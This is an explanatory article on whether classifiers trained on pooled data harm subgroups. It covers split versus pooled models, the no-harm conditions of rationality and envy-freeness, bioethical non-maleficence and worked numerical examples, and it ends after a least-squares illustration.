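# Do No Harm in Classification: When a Model Trained on Pooled Data Costs a Subgroup Accuracy

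## One model for everyone or one for each group

A classifier is a rule that takes some facts about a person and predicts another, usually a yes or no, such as whether a skin lesion is malignant or whether a borrower will repay a loan. In machine learning, a computer derives the rule from past cases whose answers are known. Developers usually pool everyone's cases, and the resulting model can be less accurate for one group, such as women or older patients, than a model derived from that group's cases alone. Some researchers treat this shortfall as a breach of non-maleficence, the bioethical principle of not causing harm, and have tried to work out when it arises and when separate models would fix it. Their work applies mostly to fields like medicine, where the law often allows a prediction to depend on sex or age, so someone has to choose between one shared model and several.

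Doctors already use different thresholds for men and women when treating an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery that usually kills if it bursts. Surgeons decide when to operate largely by the aneurysm's diameter. Kerr, Sen and colleagues (2025) report in *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* that the current recommendation is to operate at 5.0 cm in women and 5.5 cm in men, and that women's aneurysms tend to rupture at smaller diameters. A single threshold would therefore be wrong for at least one sex.

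### How a classifier learns

Features are the facts that go into a classifier, such as age or the diameter of an aneurysm, and the label is the true answer. In the chapter *Classification* of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan define accuracy as the probability that the classifier's guess equals the label, and error as the probability that it does not. They also give a rule with the highest possible accuracy, which is to find the share of people with each combination of features whose label is yes, and guess yes if that share is above one half. The labeling function gives this share for each combination. In practice nobody knows this function, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features and most never appear in the data.

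Training is the substitute. A developer first fixes a model class, the set of models from which the procedure may choose. It might contain every rule of the form "yes if the diameter exceeds c", or every linear classifier, meaning every rule that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the sum is above zero. The procedure then searches the class for the model with the lowest training error:

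training error = (training examples guessed wrong) ÷ (all training examples)

In *Machine Learning*, a review for physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) call the general principle empirical risk minimization. Many procedures minimize a smoother penalty instead of the count of mistakes, because the count changes in jumps and gives the usual optimization methods no slope to follow.

What matters to a patient is the model's true error, its rate of mistakes on new people. This can differ from its training error, the rate of mistakes on the data used to build it. For example, a model that memorizes every patient in the training data and flips a coin for anybody else has a training error of zero and a true error of one half. This is an extreme case of overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data that do not recur. The risk generally grows with the flexibility of the model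 class and shrinks with more training examples, although, as Duarte and colleagues point out, some very large neural networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. A model class that is too simple leads to underfitting, in which both errors stay high. Developers estimate true error by holding back some data and testing the finished model on it.

### Pooled, coupled and split models

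Logistic regression is a convenient model class for comparing the ways of handling groups, and a realistic one. In the *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection*, for example, it was the dominant method, used in 11 reports. It rests on the function

logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with logistic(0) equal to one half. Let x be a person's list of features, w a list of weights, and w · x the sum of each feature times its weight. The list x includes a constant 1, so that one of the weights can act as a starting level. Let s be 0 for members of group A and 1 for members of group B. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, set three kinds of model side by side, which in lightly adapted notation are:

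- pooled: h(x) = logistic(w · x)
- coupled: h(s, x) = logistic(w · x + b·s)
- split: h_A(x) = logistic(w_A · x) for group A, and h_B(x) = logistic(w_B · x) for group B

The pooled model, which Wang and colleagues call group-blind, does not take group membership s as an input, so two people with the same features get the same probability whatever group they belong to. The coupled model takes s as an input, but only to add a fixed amount b to the score of everyone in group B. All the other weights are the same for both groups, so a feature that raises the score in one group raises it in the other. The two aneurysm thresholds work this way, since a larger diameter counts toward surgery for everyone and sex moves the cut-off by half a centimeter.

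The developer trains each split model on one group's data and uses it only for that group, so a feature can count heavily for women and hardly at all for men, or even have opposite effects on their predictions. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gave such models their other common name, decoupled. Split models have more weights to estimate. With twenty features and the constant, the pooled model has 21 weights, the coupled model 22 and the pair of split models 42.

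### How pooling can fail a group

In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) built a small artificial dataset in which pooling works very badly. It has two features, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. The features could represent two symptoms, and the label whether the person has a disease. Group A contributes 604 examples and group B 600. The table gives the number of people with each label (yes first, then no) and the guess that makes the fewest mistakes.

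| (x1, x2) | A: yes / no | Best for A | B: yes / no | Best for B | Pooled: yes / no | Pooled guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50 / 101 | no | 100 / 50 | yes | 150 / 151 | no |
| (0, 1) | 101 / 50 | yes | 50 / 100 | no | 151 / 150 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 101 / 50 | yes | 50 / 100 | no | 151 / 150 | yes |
| (1, 1) | 101 / 50 | yes | 50 / 100 | no | 151 / 150 | yes |

The first row covers people with neither symptom. In group A most of them are healthy, so the best guess is no, which is wrong for 50 people. In group B most of them are ill, so the best guess is yes, which is also wrong for 50. Together, the groups have 150 ill people and 151 healthy ones, so the best pooled guess is no, which is wrong for 100 members of group B.

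The other three rows have identical counts, with the directions reversed. Having either symptom or both makes disease likely in group A (101 with the disease, 50 without) and unlikely in group B (50 with, 100 without). The combined count in each row is 151 to 150 for yes, again a difference of one person, and the pooled guess of yes is wrong for 100 members of group B.

Across the four rows, group A's best classifier makes 200 mistakes on 604 people, and group B's makes 200 on 600. Both error rates are about 33%, and no classifier that uses only these two features can do better, because people with identical symptoms have different labels. The pooled classifier matches A's best classifier in every row, so group A's error rate stays at about 33%. Group B's rises to 400/600, about 67%, which is worse than tossing a coin and the highest that any rule based on these features could produce.

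Training minimizes the total number of mistakes on the pooled data, so it chooses A's rule. That rule makes 200 + 400 = 600 mistakes on the 1,204 examples, while B's rule would make 404 + 200 = 604. Ustun and colleagues call the outcome a "tyranny of the majority", though group A outnumbers group B here by only 604 to 600. Adding two people from group B to each of the four rows, with B's usual label for that row, would reverse the prediction in every row and give group A the 67% error rate.

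A richer model class would not help. There are sixteen ways to assign yes and no to the four rows, and in every row, each one gives the wrong guess for one of the groups, because the best guess for A is the wrong guess for B. The groups have opposite labeling functions, and the pooled model has no input that indicates which one applies. Dwork and colleagues give a starker example, in which a single feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups but in opposite directions. The most accurate linear classifier that ignores group membership then classifies every member of the majority correctly and every member of the minority incorrectly.

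A common response to unequal error rates is to demand equal ones. In this table a developer could train the pooled model under the constraint that it be equally accurate for both groups, and the arithmetic shows what would happen. Each row in which the rule sides with A costs A 50 mistakes and B 100. Each row in which it sides with B costs A 101 and B 50. The possible outcomes are then:

| Rows decided A's way | Error rate in A | Error rate in B |
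|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 42% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 42% |
| 0 | 67% | 33% |

Only the middle line satisfies the constraint. One rule that produces it predicts yes for people with both symptoms and no for everyone else, which gives 302 mistakes in 604 for group A and 300 in 600 for group B. The two groups now have equal accuracy, but the test is no better than a coin flip for either. Group B does better than under the unconstrained pooled model, but each group's error rate is about 17 percentage points higher than it would be with its own classifier. Separate models would give both groups an error rate of 33% without making either worse off. This is a strong reason to doubt equal accuracy as a goal in diagnosis, at least where separate models are an option.

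### The price of splitting

The table is invented, and real groups rarely contradict each other so neatly, but smaller effects of the same kind do seem to occur. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, some on a balanced mixture of three skin-tone groups and some on one group only. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the lightest-skinned group, the AUC was 0.83 with the mixed model and 0.87 with the group's own model. For the middle group, it was 0.86 with the mixed model and 0.89 with the group's own, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the darkest-skinned group, it was 0.93 with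 both.

But every model in this comparison was trained on 165 images. The mixed set was balanced, so it would have held about 55 images from each group, roughly a third as many as that group's own model was trained on. A hospital with 55 images per group would instead have to choose between one model trained on all 165 and three models trained on 55 each. The experiment is good evidence that the groups differ in ways that affect the classifier, but it does not show which option the hospital should choose.

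The aneurysm study is closer to the hospital's position, because its general model learned from both sexes' data and each sex-specific model learned only from data from one sex. Kerr and colleagues had data on 378 men and only 159 women, and they repeated the comparison on five random splits of the data. For women, the women's model had a higher average AUC than the general model (0.87 versus 0.80) but a lower average accuracy (82% versus 86%). Each test set held only about thirty women, so a single patient changes the accuracy by about three percentage points. Kerr and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, and it does not show with any confidence which model is better for women.

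Separate models sometimes do worse than a combined one. *Development and external validation of a short prognostic screening instrument for PTSD* reports models that predict post-traumatic stress disorder a year after an injury or similar trauma. On held-back data from the original source, the combined and sex-specific models all had AUCs of 0.95 or more. On data from elsewhere, the combined decision tree fell to 0.68, the men's tree to 0.55 and the women's to 0.45, which is worse than guessing. A second algorithm gave 0.73 for the combined model, 0.74 for the men's and 0.57 for the women's. The comparison is inexact because the combined figures cover both sexes, and sample size may be only part of the reason the separate models did worse.

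In the artificial table, splitting the data by group doesn't reduce accuracy, because 600 people are plenty for settling four yes-or-no guesses. Real models have far more to estimate, and a small group may have only a few dozen cases of the outcome (the aneurysm data included 36 women whose aneurysms ruptured or needed repair). Splitting gives such a group a model that isn't fitted mainly to other people, but that model has to be learned from those few cases alone.

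## Deciding what counts as harming a group

A small group can lose accuracy under a pooled model or under a model of its own. Calling either loss a harm requires a standard, and most researchers who use the word take theirs from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979. The book sets out four principles for medicine: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. Researchers working on classifiers have mostly used non-maleficence and beneficence.

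### What the principles ask of doctors

Non-maleficence is a doctor's duty not to inflict harm. According to a summary in *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, beneficence is the duty to prevent and remove harm, promote good, and weigh an action's possible goods against its possible harms. The Belmont Report, the 1978 document behind American research ethics, had treated "do no harm" as one part of beneficence, but Beauchamp and Childress separated the two. In a passage that *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* quotes, they argue that duties not to injure people are distinct from duties to benefit them, and stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* adds that people must impartially follow rules against harming others, while rules about helping sometimes let them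 favor one person over another.

Neither principle is absolute. In *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) argue that if an act will harm someone, that is a reason against it, but important enough reasons in its favor can outweigh the harm. A medical researcher may expose volunteers to some risk, for instance, if they consent and the likely benefits justify it. Beneficence has limits too, since ordinary morality doesn't require a physician to walk unprotected into an epidemic. Several of the papers on classifiers are stricter than the ethicists and treat non-maleficence as a constraint that no gain to other groups can override. Under that constraint, a model that prevents many deaths in one group fails if it makes slightly more errors in another.

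It is also debatable whether principles for doctors bind the people who build classifiers. Childress and Beauchamp (*Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics*, 2021) defend their principles as part of a morality that everyone shares, against critics who think medicine has its own ethics. If the critics are right, a bank or a software company needs some other reason to adopt these principles.

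### From fair division to fair use

The formal conditions come from economics. In the theory of fair division, a way of sharing goods is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, applied this idea to groups and classifiers. Let B_g(h) be the share of group g that gets the good outcome, such as a loan, under classifier h. Let h_g be group g's own classifier, and h_par a classifier that gives every group the good outcome at the same rate. They proposed two conditions:

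- preferred treatment: B_g(h_g) ≥ B_g(h_k) for all groups g and k
- preferred impact: B_g(h_g) ≥ B_g(h_par) for every group g

In this basic form, neither condition depends on whether the predictions are right. A group prefers whichever classifier approves more of its members, including those who will default. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) calls this notion fundamentally different from its own notion of envy-freeness, despite the resemblance. Zafar and colleagues also allow a narrower measure, such as the share of non-reoffending defendants who get bail.

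Ustun and colleagues replaced the good outcome with accuracy, and the equal-rates classifier with the pooled model. They also supplied the medical reading, in which beneficence asks for the most accurate model for each group and non-maleficence forbids harming any group along the way. Let R_g(h) be the true error of model h in group g, and h_0 the pooled model. Their conditions are:

- rationality: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_0) for every group g
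- envy-freeness: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_k) for all groups g and k

A pair of models can satisfy one condition and fail the other, as these invented error rates show.

| | Pooled model | Women's model | Men's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 18% | 15% |
| Men | 14% | 19% | 12% |

Both groups do better with their own model than with the pooled one, so rationality holds. But envy-freeness fails because women would get fewer errors from the men's model. This can happen when the developer has data on few women and the two sexes are fairly similar. The remedy is to use the men's model for everyone.

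Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, extended the conditions to any model that takes group membership as an input, including coupled models. In their version, h_g is the model with its group input set to g. They call a model's use of group membership "fair use" if it satisfies both rationality and envy-freeness. The term comes from copyright law, where it means using someone's work without permission, and their argument is about consent. A patient who reports their sex or HIV status should get better predictions in return. Rationality fails if the patient would do better by withholding the information and getting the pooled model's prediction, and envy-freeness fails if the patient would do better by lying. They consider a model coercive if it requires the information anyway.

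Later papers vary the conditions. In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) keep both conditions but have an algorithm form the groups from people's features, for cases where nobody has recorded race or sex. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep only the comparison with the pooled model, which they call the no-harm constraint.

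### The choice of baseline

All these conditions require a group to do at least as well under a model as it would under some alternative. An assessor has to choose the alternative, and that choice can change whether the model counts as harming the group. Suppose a hospital is considering a new model that misdiagnoses 200 of every 1,000 older patients. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

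| Baseline | Errors per 1,000 older patients | Errors with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Best model attainable for older patients | 120 | 80 more |
| Pooled model | 180 | 20 more |
| Risk score the hospital uses now | 220 | 20 fewer |
| Doctors' judgment with no model | 300 | 100 fewer |

The new model harms older patients by the first two baselines and helps them by the last two. Each baseline suits a different question. The pooled model is the right comparison for a patient deciding whether to state an age on a form, because it would be used if the patient left the box blank. The current score is the right comparison for a hospital board deciding whether to replace it. The best attainable model is the natural baseline for beneficence, although nobody knows its exact error rate.

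Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that the relevant comparison depends on the question being asked. In Thieme's view, a situation raises questions about what would be good for someone, and only some of the possible acts are relevant alternatives for answering them. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, doubts that making harm relative to a contrast solves the problems with comparative accounts. An assessor can avoid this dispute by reporting the comparison itself, such as "20 more errors per 1,000 than the pooled model", instead of just calling the result "harmful".

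Whether a group counts as harmed also depends on which pooled model is used for comparison. Ustun and colleagues use the one that makes the fewest errors in total, while Wang and colleagues compare split models with the group-blind model that does best for whichever group is worst off. In the artificial symptom data described earlier, the first model has error rates of 33% for group A and 67% for group B, and the second has 50% for both. A model with a 40% error rate for group A would therefore harm that group compared with the first model but benefit it compared with the second.

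A classifier can also satisfy both rationality and envy-freeness while being much less accurate for a group than it could be. With the same data, a developer could give group A its best classifier and toss a coin for each member of group B. Group B's error rate would be 50%, which is lower than the 67% it would get from either the pooled model or group A's classifier. Group A would gain nothing by switching to the coin. Both conditions are therefore met, even though group B could have had an error rate of 33%.

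### Failing to split: harm or withheld benefit

If a hospital keeps a pooled model when separate models would work better for older patients, it is unclear whether the hospital harms those patients or only fails to help them. The difference matters if the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help, as Beauchamp and Childress hold.

DeGrazia and Millum compare three accounts of harm. On the historical account, you harm people if you leave them worse off than before. On the counterfactual account, you harm them if you leave them worse off than they would have been without your intervention. On a noncomparative account, you harm them by putting them in a bad state, such as pain or injury, whatever the alternative was. For the hospital, the historical baseline is the current risk score, and the counterfactual baseline is whatever the hospital would otherwise have done. The noncomparative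 account needs no baseline, and it would suit an absolute limit on misdiagnosis better than a comparison between models.

DeGrazia and Millum defend the counterfactual account with the case of a pharmacist who carelessly gives a sick child only part of a prescribed dose. The child improves, but less than she would have with the full dose. On the historical account, she is not harmed, which seems wrong. Older patients would be in the child's position if the hospital had been about to install the pooled model but installed the new one instead. Errors for these patients would fall from 220 to 200 per 1,000, but with the pooled model they would have fallen to 180. DeGrazia and Millum also argue that the noncomparative account cannot explain why death harms people, because a dead person is not in any state.

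The counterfactual account, however, seems to count too many things as harms. In an example from *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), Batman does not give Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, yet Batman has not harmed him. The paper's solution is to separate whether a harm exists from who is responsible for it. DeGrazia and Millum likewise hold people responsible for a harm only if they caused it or had a duty to prevent it. Batman had no duty to give Robin the clubs, unlike the pharmacist, who was obliged to supply the full dose.

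Whether failing to split is a harm therefore depends largely on what the developer owes the group. A hospital has taken on the care of its patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bernard Gert, a philosopher who denied any general obligation to be beneficent, still accepted that professional roles carry such duties. A hospital that knows about the accuracy gap and has the data to close it looks much like the pharmacist. If closing the gap would take years of new data collection, keeping the pooled model looks more like a failure to benefit.

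Careless splitting is easier to judge. A hospital that moves a small group from an adequate pooled model to a worse one of its own leaves that group worse off than it was before and than it would have been otherwise. Non-maleficence is therefore a stronger objection to careless splitting than to pooling, and the case against pooling rests mainly on beneficence. Rationality and envy-freeness fit this reading. A single pooled model always satisfies both, because every group's model is the pooled model and no group has a different one to envy. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that a group-blind classifier may cause harm unintentionally, a claim that requires a more demanding baseline, such as the best model each group could have.

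### The choice of measure

So far, harm has meant a higher error rate, which counts all mistakes equally. Doctors usually weigh false negatives, where an ill person is told that nothing is wrong, differently from false positives, where a healthy person is alarmed. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, 100 of them ill, and two models perform as follows.

| | Ill people missed | Healthy people flagged | Error rate |
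|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 20 | 130 | 15% |
| Group's own model | 40 | 60 | 10% |

The group's own model makes a third fewer errors than the pooled model but misses twice as many ill people. It adds 20 missed cases and removes 70 false alarms, so it is better for the group only if a missed case is less than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. For a cancer that is curable when doctors catch it early, most people would consider a missed case far worse than that.

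Many medical models predict a risk instead of a yes or no. Such a model is calibrated if the risks match what happens, so that about 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the disease. AUC doesn't measure calibration, only how well the model ranks patients by risk. Suppose a model predicts half of everyone's true risk, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. Patients whose true risk is between 10% and 20% will then go untreated. Comparing AUCs would miss this harm, because halving every risk leaves the order of patients the same.

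Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend using the error rate when people want correct answers, and expected calibration error, which summarizes the mismatch between predicted and actual risks, when they want reliable risk estimates. They advise against judging models by the smoother penalties that developers use in training. Wang and colleagues analyze false error rates as well as standard losses, because a high false error rate in medical diagnosis can cause unintended harm. These measures can conflict, as in the aneurysm study, where the women's model had a higher AUC but lower accuracy than the general model. The assessor should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, based on the decision the prediction will inform.

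### Group averages and the people in them

Ustun and colleagues say that rationality and envy-freeness ensure that a majority of each group would choose its own model, provided people prefer lower error. Cai and colleagues repeat the claim but note that their definition does not require every individual to prefer the model they get. However, the conditions concern a group's average error, which can fall even when most members do worse. In this invented example, a group of 1,000 has 600 people with mild symptoms and 400 with severe ones.

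| | Errors under pooled model | Errors under group's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Mild symptoms (600 people) | 60 (10%) | 72 (12%) |
| Severe symptoms (400 people) | 160 (40%) | 80 (20%) |
| Whole group | 220 (22%) | 152 (15.2%) |

The group's own model satisfies rationality by a wide margin. But the 60% of the group with mild symptoms would prefer the pooled model if they knew these figures.

The claim of unanimous preference holds if members know only each model's average error for their group, because they then all have the same reason to prefer the group's own model. Suriyakumar and colleagues make this assumption when they show that fair use gives people a reason to report their group truthfully, because they calculate each person's expected error as an average over the whole group. A weaker claim about majorities is also true. When two yes-or-no models disagree about a person, exactly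 one of them is right, so if the group's own model makes fewer errors on the group, it is right about most of the members on whom the models disagree. Those members may be a small part of the group, and they cannot know beforehand which model will be right about them.

Zafar and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that individuals may not share their group's collective preference. Using finer groups reduces this problem but does not remove it. Ustun and colleagues apply their conditions to the smallest groups that the recorded attributes define, such as older women, because a model can harm older women even if it is harmless on average for women and for older people. However, error is harder to measure in smaller groups. One of Cai and colleagues' learned groups may also contain both men and women. Such a group could gain on average while the women in it lose, so an assessor concerned about women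 has to measure their error separately.

### Parity and leveling down

Most research on fair classification requires parity, meaning that some quantity must be equal across groups, such as accuracy, a particular error rate, or the share of people who get the good outcome. The no-harm conditions allow unequal accuracy as long as no group falls below its baseline. A model that is 95% accurate for men and 85% accurate for women fails accuracy parity but can satisfy the no-harm conditions.

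A well-known weakness of parity is that a developer can achieve it by making the better-off group worse off, with no gain to anyone. Philosophers call this leveling down. Zafar and colleagues give a fictional example in which a classifier reaches equal rates of good outcomes by turning down women who qualify. They call the general problem a "tragedy of impact parity". Tan and colleagues report a real case that is worse than leveling down. On a set of skin images, a standard model's AUC differed by 13% between younger and older patients. Methods that enforced parity narrowed the gap but lowered the AUC for both groups.

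In some cases, whether a model levels down depends on the baseline. In the artificial symptom data, equal accuracy leaves both groups worse off than separate models would. Compared with the pooled model, though, it lowers accuracy for group A and raises it for group B. Cai and colleagues argue that sacrificing accuracy for parity in health care violates both beneficence and non-maleficence. Their argument is most convincing when separate models are available. If the pooled model is the only option, a doctor might reasonably accept some loss for group A to spare group B a 67% error rate.

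Developers can also combine the two approaches. One version of Tan and colleagues' method minimizes the accuracy gap between groups, gives some weight to overall accuracy, and requires that no group do worse than under the pooled model. This rules out harm relative to the pooled model, but a milder kind of leveling down remains possible. Suppose the pooled model is 90% accurate for young patients and 80% for old ones, and the groups' own models are 95% and 82% accurate. Using both separate models leaves a gap of 13 points, and using only the older patients' model leaves a gap of 8. If overall accuracy gets little weight, young patients will stay at 90%, although raising them to 95% would not reduce accuracy for older patients.

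Ustun and colleagues, who advocate preference-based conditions, still think parity suits some decisions, such as hiring and sentencing, where unequal treatment can perpetuate wrongful discrimination. Job applicants compete for scarce positions, so it matters how the employer treats one group relative to another. But a patient who wants to know whether a mole is cancerous gains nothing from another patient's misdiagnosis. No-harm conditions are therefore the better starting point for diagnosis, and a remaining gap between groups is a reason to look for improvements for the group that does worse.

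### Objections to accuracy as the measure of harm

A model's measured accuracy is its agreement with the recorded labels, and the labels may be wrong more often for one group. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 women have a disease, but doctors recognize it in only 60 of them. A model that flags exactly those 60 has a measured error rate of zero but misses 40 ill women. A model that flags all 100 makes no real mistakes but has a measured error rate of 4%. If doctors diagnose men correctly and the disease has the same signs in both sexes, a model trained only on women could easily behave like the first, and a pooled model trained mostly on men could behave like the second. Pooling would then appear to harm women in a test of rationality, although it actually protects them. More data with the same labeling errors would not help. The best remedy is to check the labels against something that doesn't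 depend on the same doctors' judgment, such as biopsies or later deaths. If this isn't possible, a finding of "no harm" means only that the model agrees with the records at least as well as before.

Another objection is that accuracy is not the same as welfare. DeGrazia and Millum's list of harms includes suffering, illness, death, and the loss of goods to which people have a legitimate claim. A wrong prediction is none of these in itself, and it leads to them only if someone acts on it or fails to act. A more accurate test for an untreatable disease may bring a patient no benefit. Patients also differ about what counts as a harm, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors may not disregard a patient's reasonable view. Suriyakumar and colleagues concede that the preference for accuracy fails in some tasks. Loan applicants, for example, mostly want the loan, and a model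 can become more accurate for a group by refusing more of its members. In diagnosis, the objection is a reason to weight errors by their consequences, as in the comparison of missed cases and false alarms. In lending, it applies to correct predictions too, because an applicant may want to avoid even an accurate refusal.

Classifying people by race can wrong them even when it makes predictions more accurate, and this objection is the hardest to answer in terms of error rates. A patient may resent having a doctor treat race as a medical fact, or may fear what others will do with the record, and can have a legitimate complaint without being any worse off medically. The complaint concerns justice and respect for autonomy, the two principles that most of this work leaves aside. Part of the answer is to let patients withhold their race and receive the pooled model's prediction, and rationality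 already assumes a choice of this kind. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that fair use is a minimum and does not amount to consent. Developers can also look for a measurement, such as a gene variant or a blood test, that provides the information for which race was a proxy. If there is none, a gain in accuracy counts in favor of using race where the law permits it, but the gain has to be large enough to justify treating people in a way that some of them object to.

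## Why splitting cannot reduce accuracy when data are unlimited

With unlimited data on every group, a developer can give each group its own model without raising any group's error rate above its rate under the pooled model. This result also depends on other conditions, and common training methods violate one of them.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let H be a model class, such as all linear classifiers, and let h_0 be a pooled model from that class. As before, R_g(h) is the true error of model h in group g. For each group, let h_g be the model in H with the lowest true error for that group. Then

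R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_0) for every group g.

Proof: h_0 is in H, and no model in H has a lower error for group g than h_g.

The pooled model h_0 is one of the candidates for the group's own model, so the best candidate is at least as accurate for that group as h_0. This holds whether the developer chose h_0 to minimize total mistakes or to minimize the worst-off group's error. The other groups' models are also in H, so no group would do better with another group's model. The best split models therefore satisfy both rationality and envy-freeness. The gain from splitting may still be zero, for example when one model is best for every group.

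Unlimited data matter because nobody can observe a model's true error. As the number of examples grows, the training error of every model in a reasonably simple class approaches its true error, so choosing the model with the lowest training error becomes as good as choosing the one with the lowest true error.

Wang and colleagues define the "benefit of splitting" as the worst-off group's error under the best pooled model minus the worst-off group's error under the best split models. With unlimited data it can't be negative, because if no group's error rises, the highest error doesn't rise either. With limited data, however, the difference can be positive even when splitting makes a group's predictions less accurate. If splitting changes two groups' error rates from 20% and 30% to 25% and 28%, the worst-off group's error falls by 2 points, but the first group's rises by 5. An assessor should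 therefore compare the models group by group.

### The same inequality on training data

Ustun and colleagues give a version for training error. If each group's model has the lowest training error for that group of any model in the class, then no group has a higher training error with its own model than with the pooled model or another group's model. The proof is the same, and it works for any amount of data.

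If a group's own model is chosen to minimize mistakes on the group's training data, it makes no more mistakes on those data than a pooled model from the same class, but it can make more on new people. Suppose 60% of a group's members have a disease, and the class contains only two models, "yes for everyone" and "no for everyone". The pooled model is "yes for everyone", which is wrong for 40% of the group. If the training data include three of the group's members, there is about a 35% chance that at least two of them are healthy, and the group's own model is then "no for everyone". That model makes fewer mistakes than the pooled model on those three people, but it is wrong for 60% of new patients from the group.

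This is overfitting, and more data make it less likely. With 101 members in the data instead of three, the probability of choosing the wrong model falls to about 2%.

### What else the guarantee requires

Even with unlimited data, five conditions have to hold:

- The group's model comes from the same class as the pooled model, or from a larger class that includes it.
- Training finds the lowest value in the class.
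- Training minimizes the same measure by which the assessor will judge harm.
- Each person gets the model for the group they actually belong to.
- The population has not changed since the developer collected the data.

Coupled models fall outside the guarantee, because training chooses their shared weights to suit all groups together.

A developer who gives a small group a simpler model to limit overfitting can easily violate the condition on the model class. Suppose both very low and very high values on a blood test indicate a disease. Of 1,000 people in the group, 100 have low values and are ill, 800 have normal values and are healthy, and 100 have high values and are ill. A pooled model with two cut-offs makes no mistakes. If the group's own model may use only one cut-off, it makes at least 100 mistakes, however much data the developer has. Dropping a feature or penalizing large weights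 more heavily can have the same effect. Suriyakumar and colleagues state the same condition for models that use group membership, whose class must include the class of the pooled model.

Training can also stop before it reaches the minimum. If the best model in the class has an error rate of 10% for a group and the pooled model has 12%, a search that ends at 14% leaves the group worse off. To satisfy rationality, though, the group's model only has to be as good as the pooled model. Ustun and colleagues suggest saving time by starting the search for each group's model from the pooled model. A search that starts there and accepts only improvements cannot end with a higher training error than the pooled model's.

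The condition on the measure fails in the earlier example, where a model lowered a group's error rate from 15% to 10% but missed twice as many ill people. The developer had minimized the error rate, so the guarantee applied to that rate but not to missed cases.

Mistakes about group membership affect split models but not the pooled model, which doesn't use group membership. In the artificial symptom data, the pooled model is already group A's best classifier, so splitting gives group A no benefit to offset such mistakes. Suppose staff record 5% of group A's members as belonging to group B, regardless of their symptoms. Those people get B's classifier, which is wrong for 67% of group A, so the group's error rate rises from 33.1%, the rate under the pooled model, to 34.8%. If staff made the same mistakes when collecting the training data, the guarantee holds for the groups as recorded, but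 it doesn't necessarily protect people recorded in the wrong group.

A change in the population can change which model is more accurate, even when the disease stays the same. In an earlier example, a group's own model had an error rate of 12% for people with mild symptoms and 20% for people with severe ones, while the pooled model had error rates of 10% and 40%. With 40% of the group severely ill, the group's own model was clearly better overall. If patients start coming in sooner and only 5% have severe symptoms, the group's own model has an error rate of 12.4% and the pooled model 11.5%. The pooled model is better whenever fewer than one patient in eleven has severe symptoms.

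This kind of change does no harm if the group's model already gives the best prediction for every combination of features, because the best prediction doesn't depend on how common the combination is. But a change in the labeling function, such as a new treatment that prevents the outcome in some patients, can make even that model less accurate than the pooled one.

### How least squares can harm a group

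Most training procedures minimize a smoother penalty, called a surrogate loss, instead of the error rate. Using one can violate the condition on the measure without the developer noticing.

Least squares is the simplest case. Code the labels as −1 for no and +1 for yes. The procedure fits a line, score = a + b·x, that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between scores and labels, and the classifier guesses yes when the score is above zero. Suppose a group has four people: two at x = −1 with the label −1, one at x = 1 with the label +1, and one at x = 20 with the label +1. A cut-off at zero would classify all four correctly. The least-squares line is

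score = −0.349 + 0.0735·x,

which crosses zero at x = 4.75. The person at x = 1 gets a negative score and a wrong guess.

Now add a second group with 50 people at x = −1, all with the label −1, and 50 at x = 1, all with the label +1. The least-squares line for all 104 people is

score = −0.045 + 0.246·x,

which crosses zero at x = 0.18 and classifies everyone correctly. The table compares the two lines on the first group.

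| Person | Label | Score, group's own line | Squared difference | Score, pooled line | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 (two people) | −1 | −0.42 | 0.67 for both | −0.29 | 1.00 for both |
| x = 1 | +1 | −0.28 (wrong) | 1.63 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| x = 20 | +1 | 1.12 | 0.01 | 4.88 | 15.05 |
| Total | | 1 mistake | 2.31 | 0 mistakes | 16.69 |

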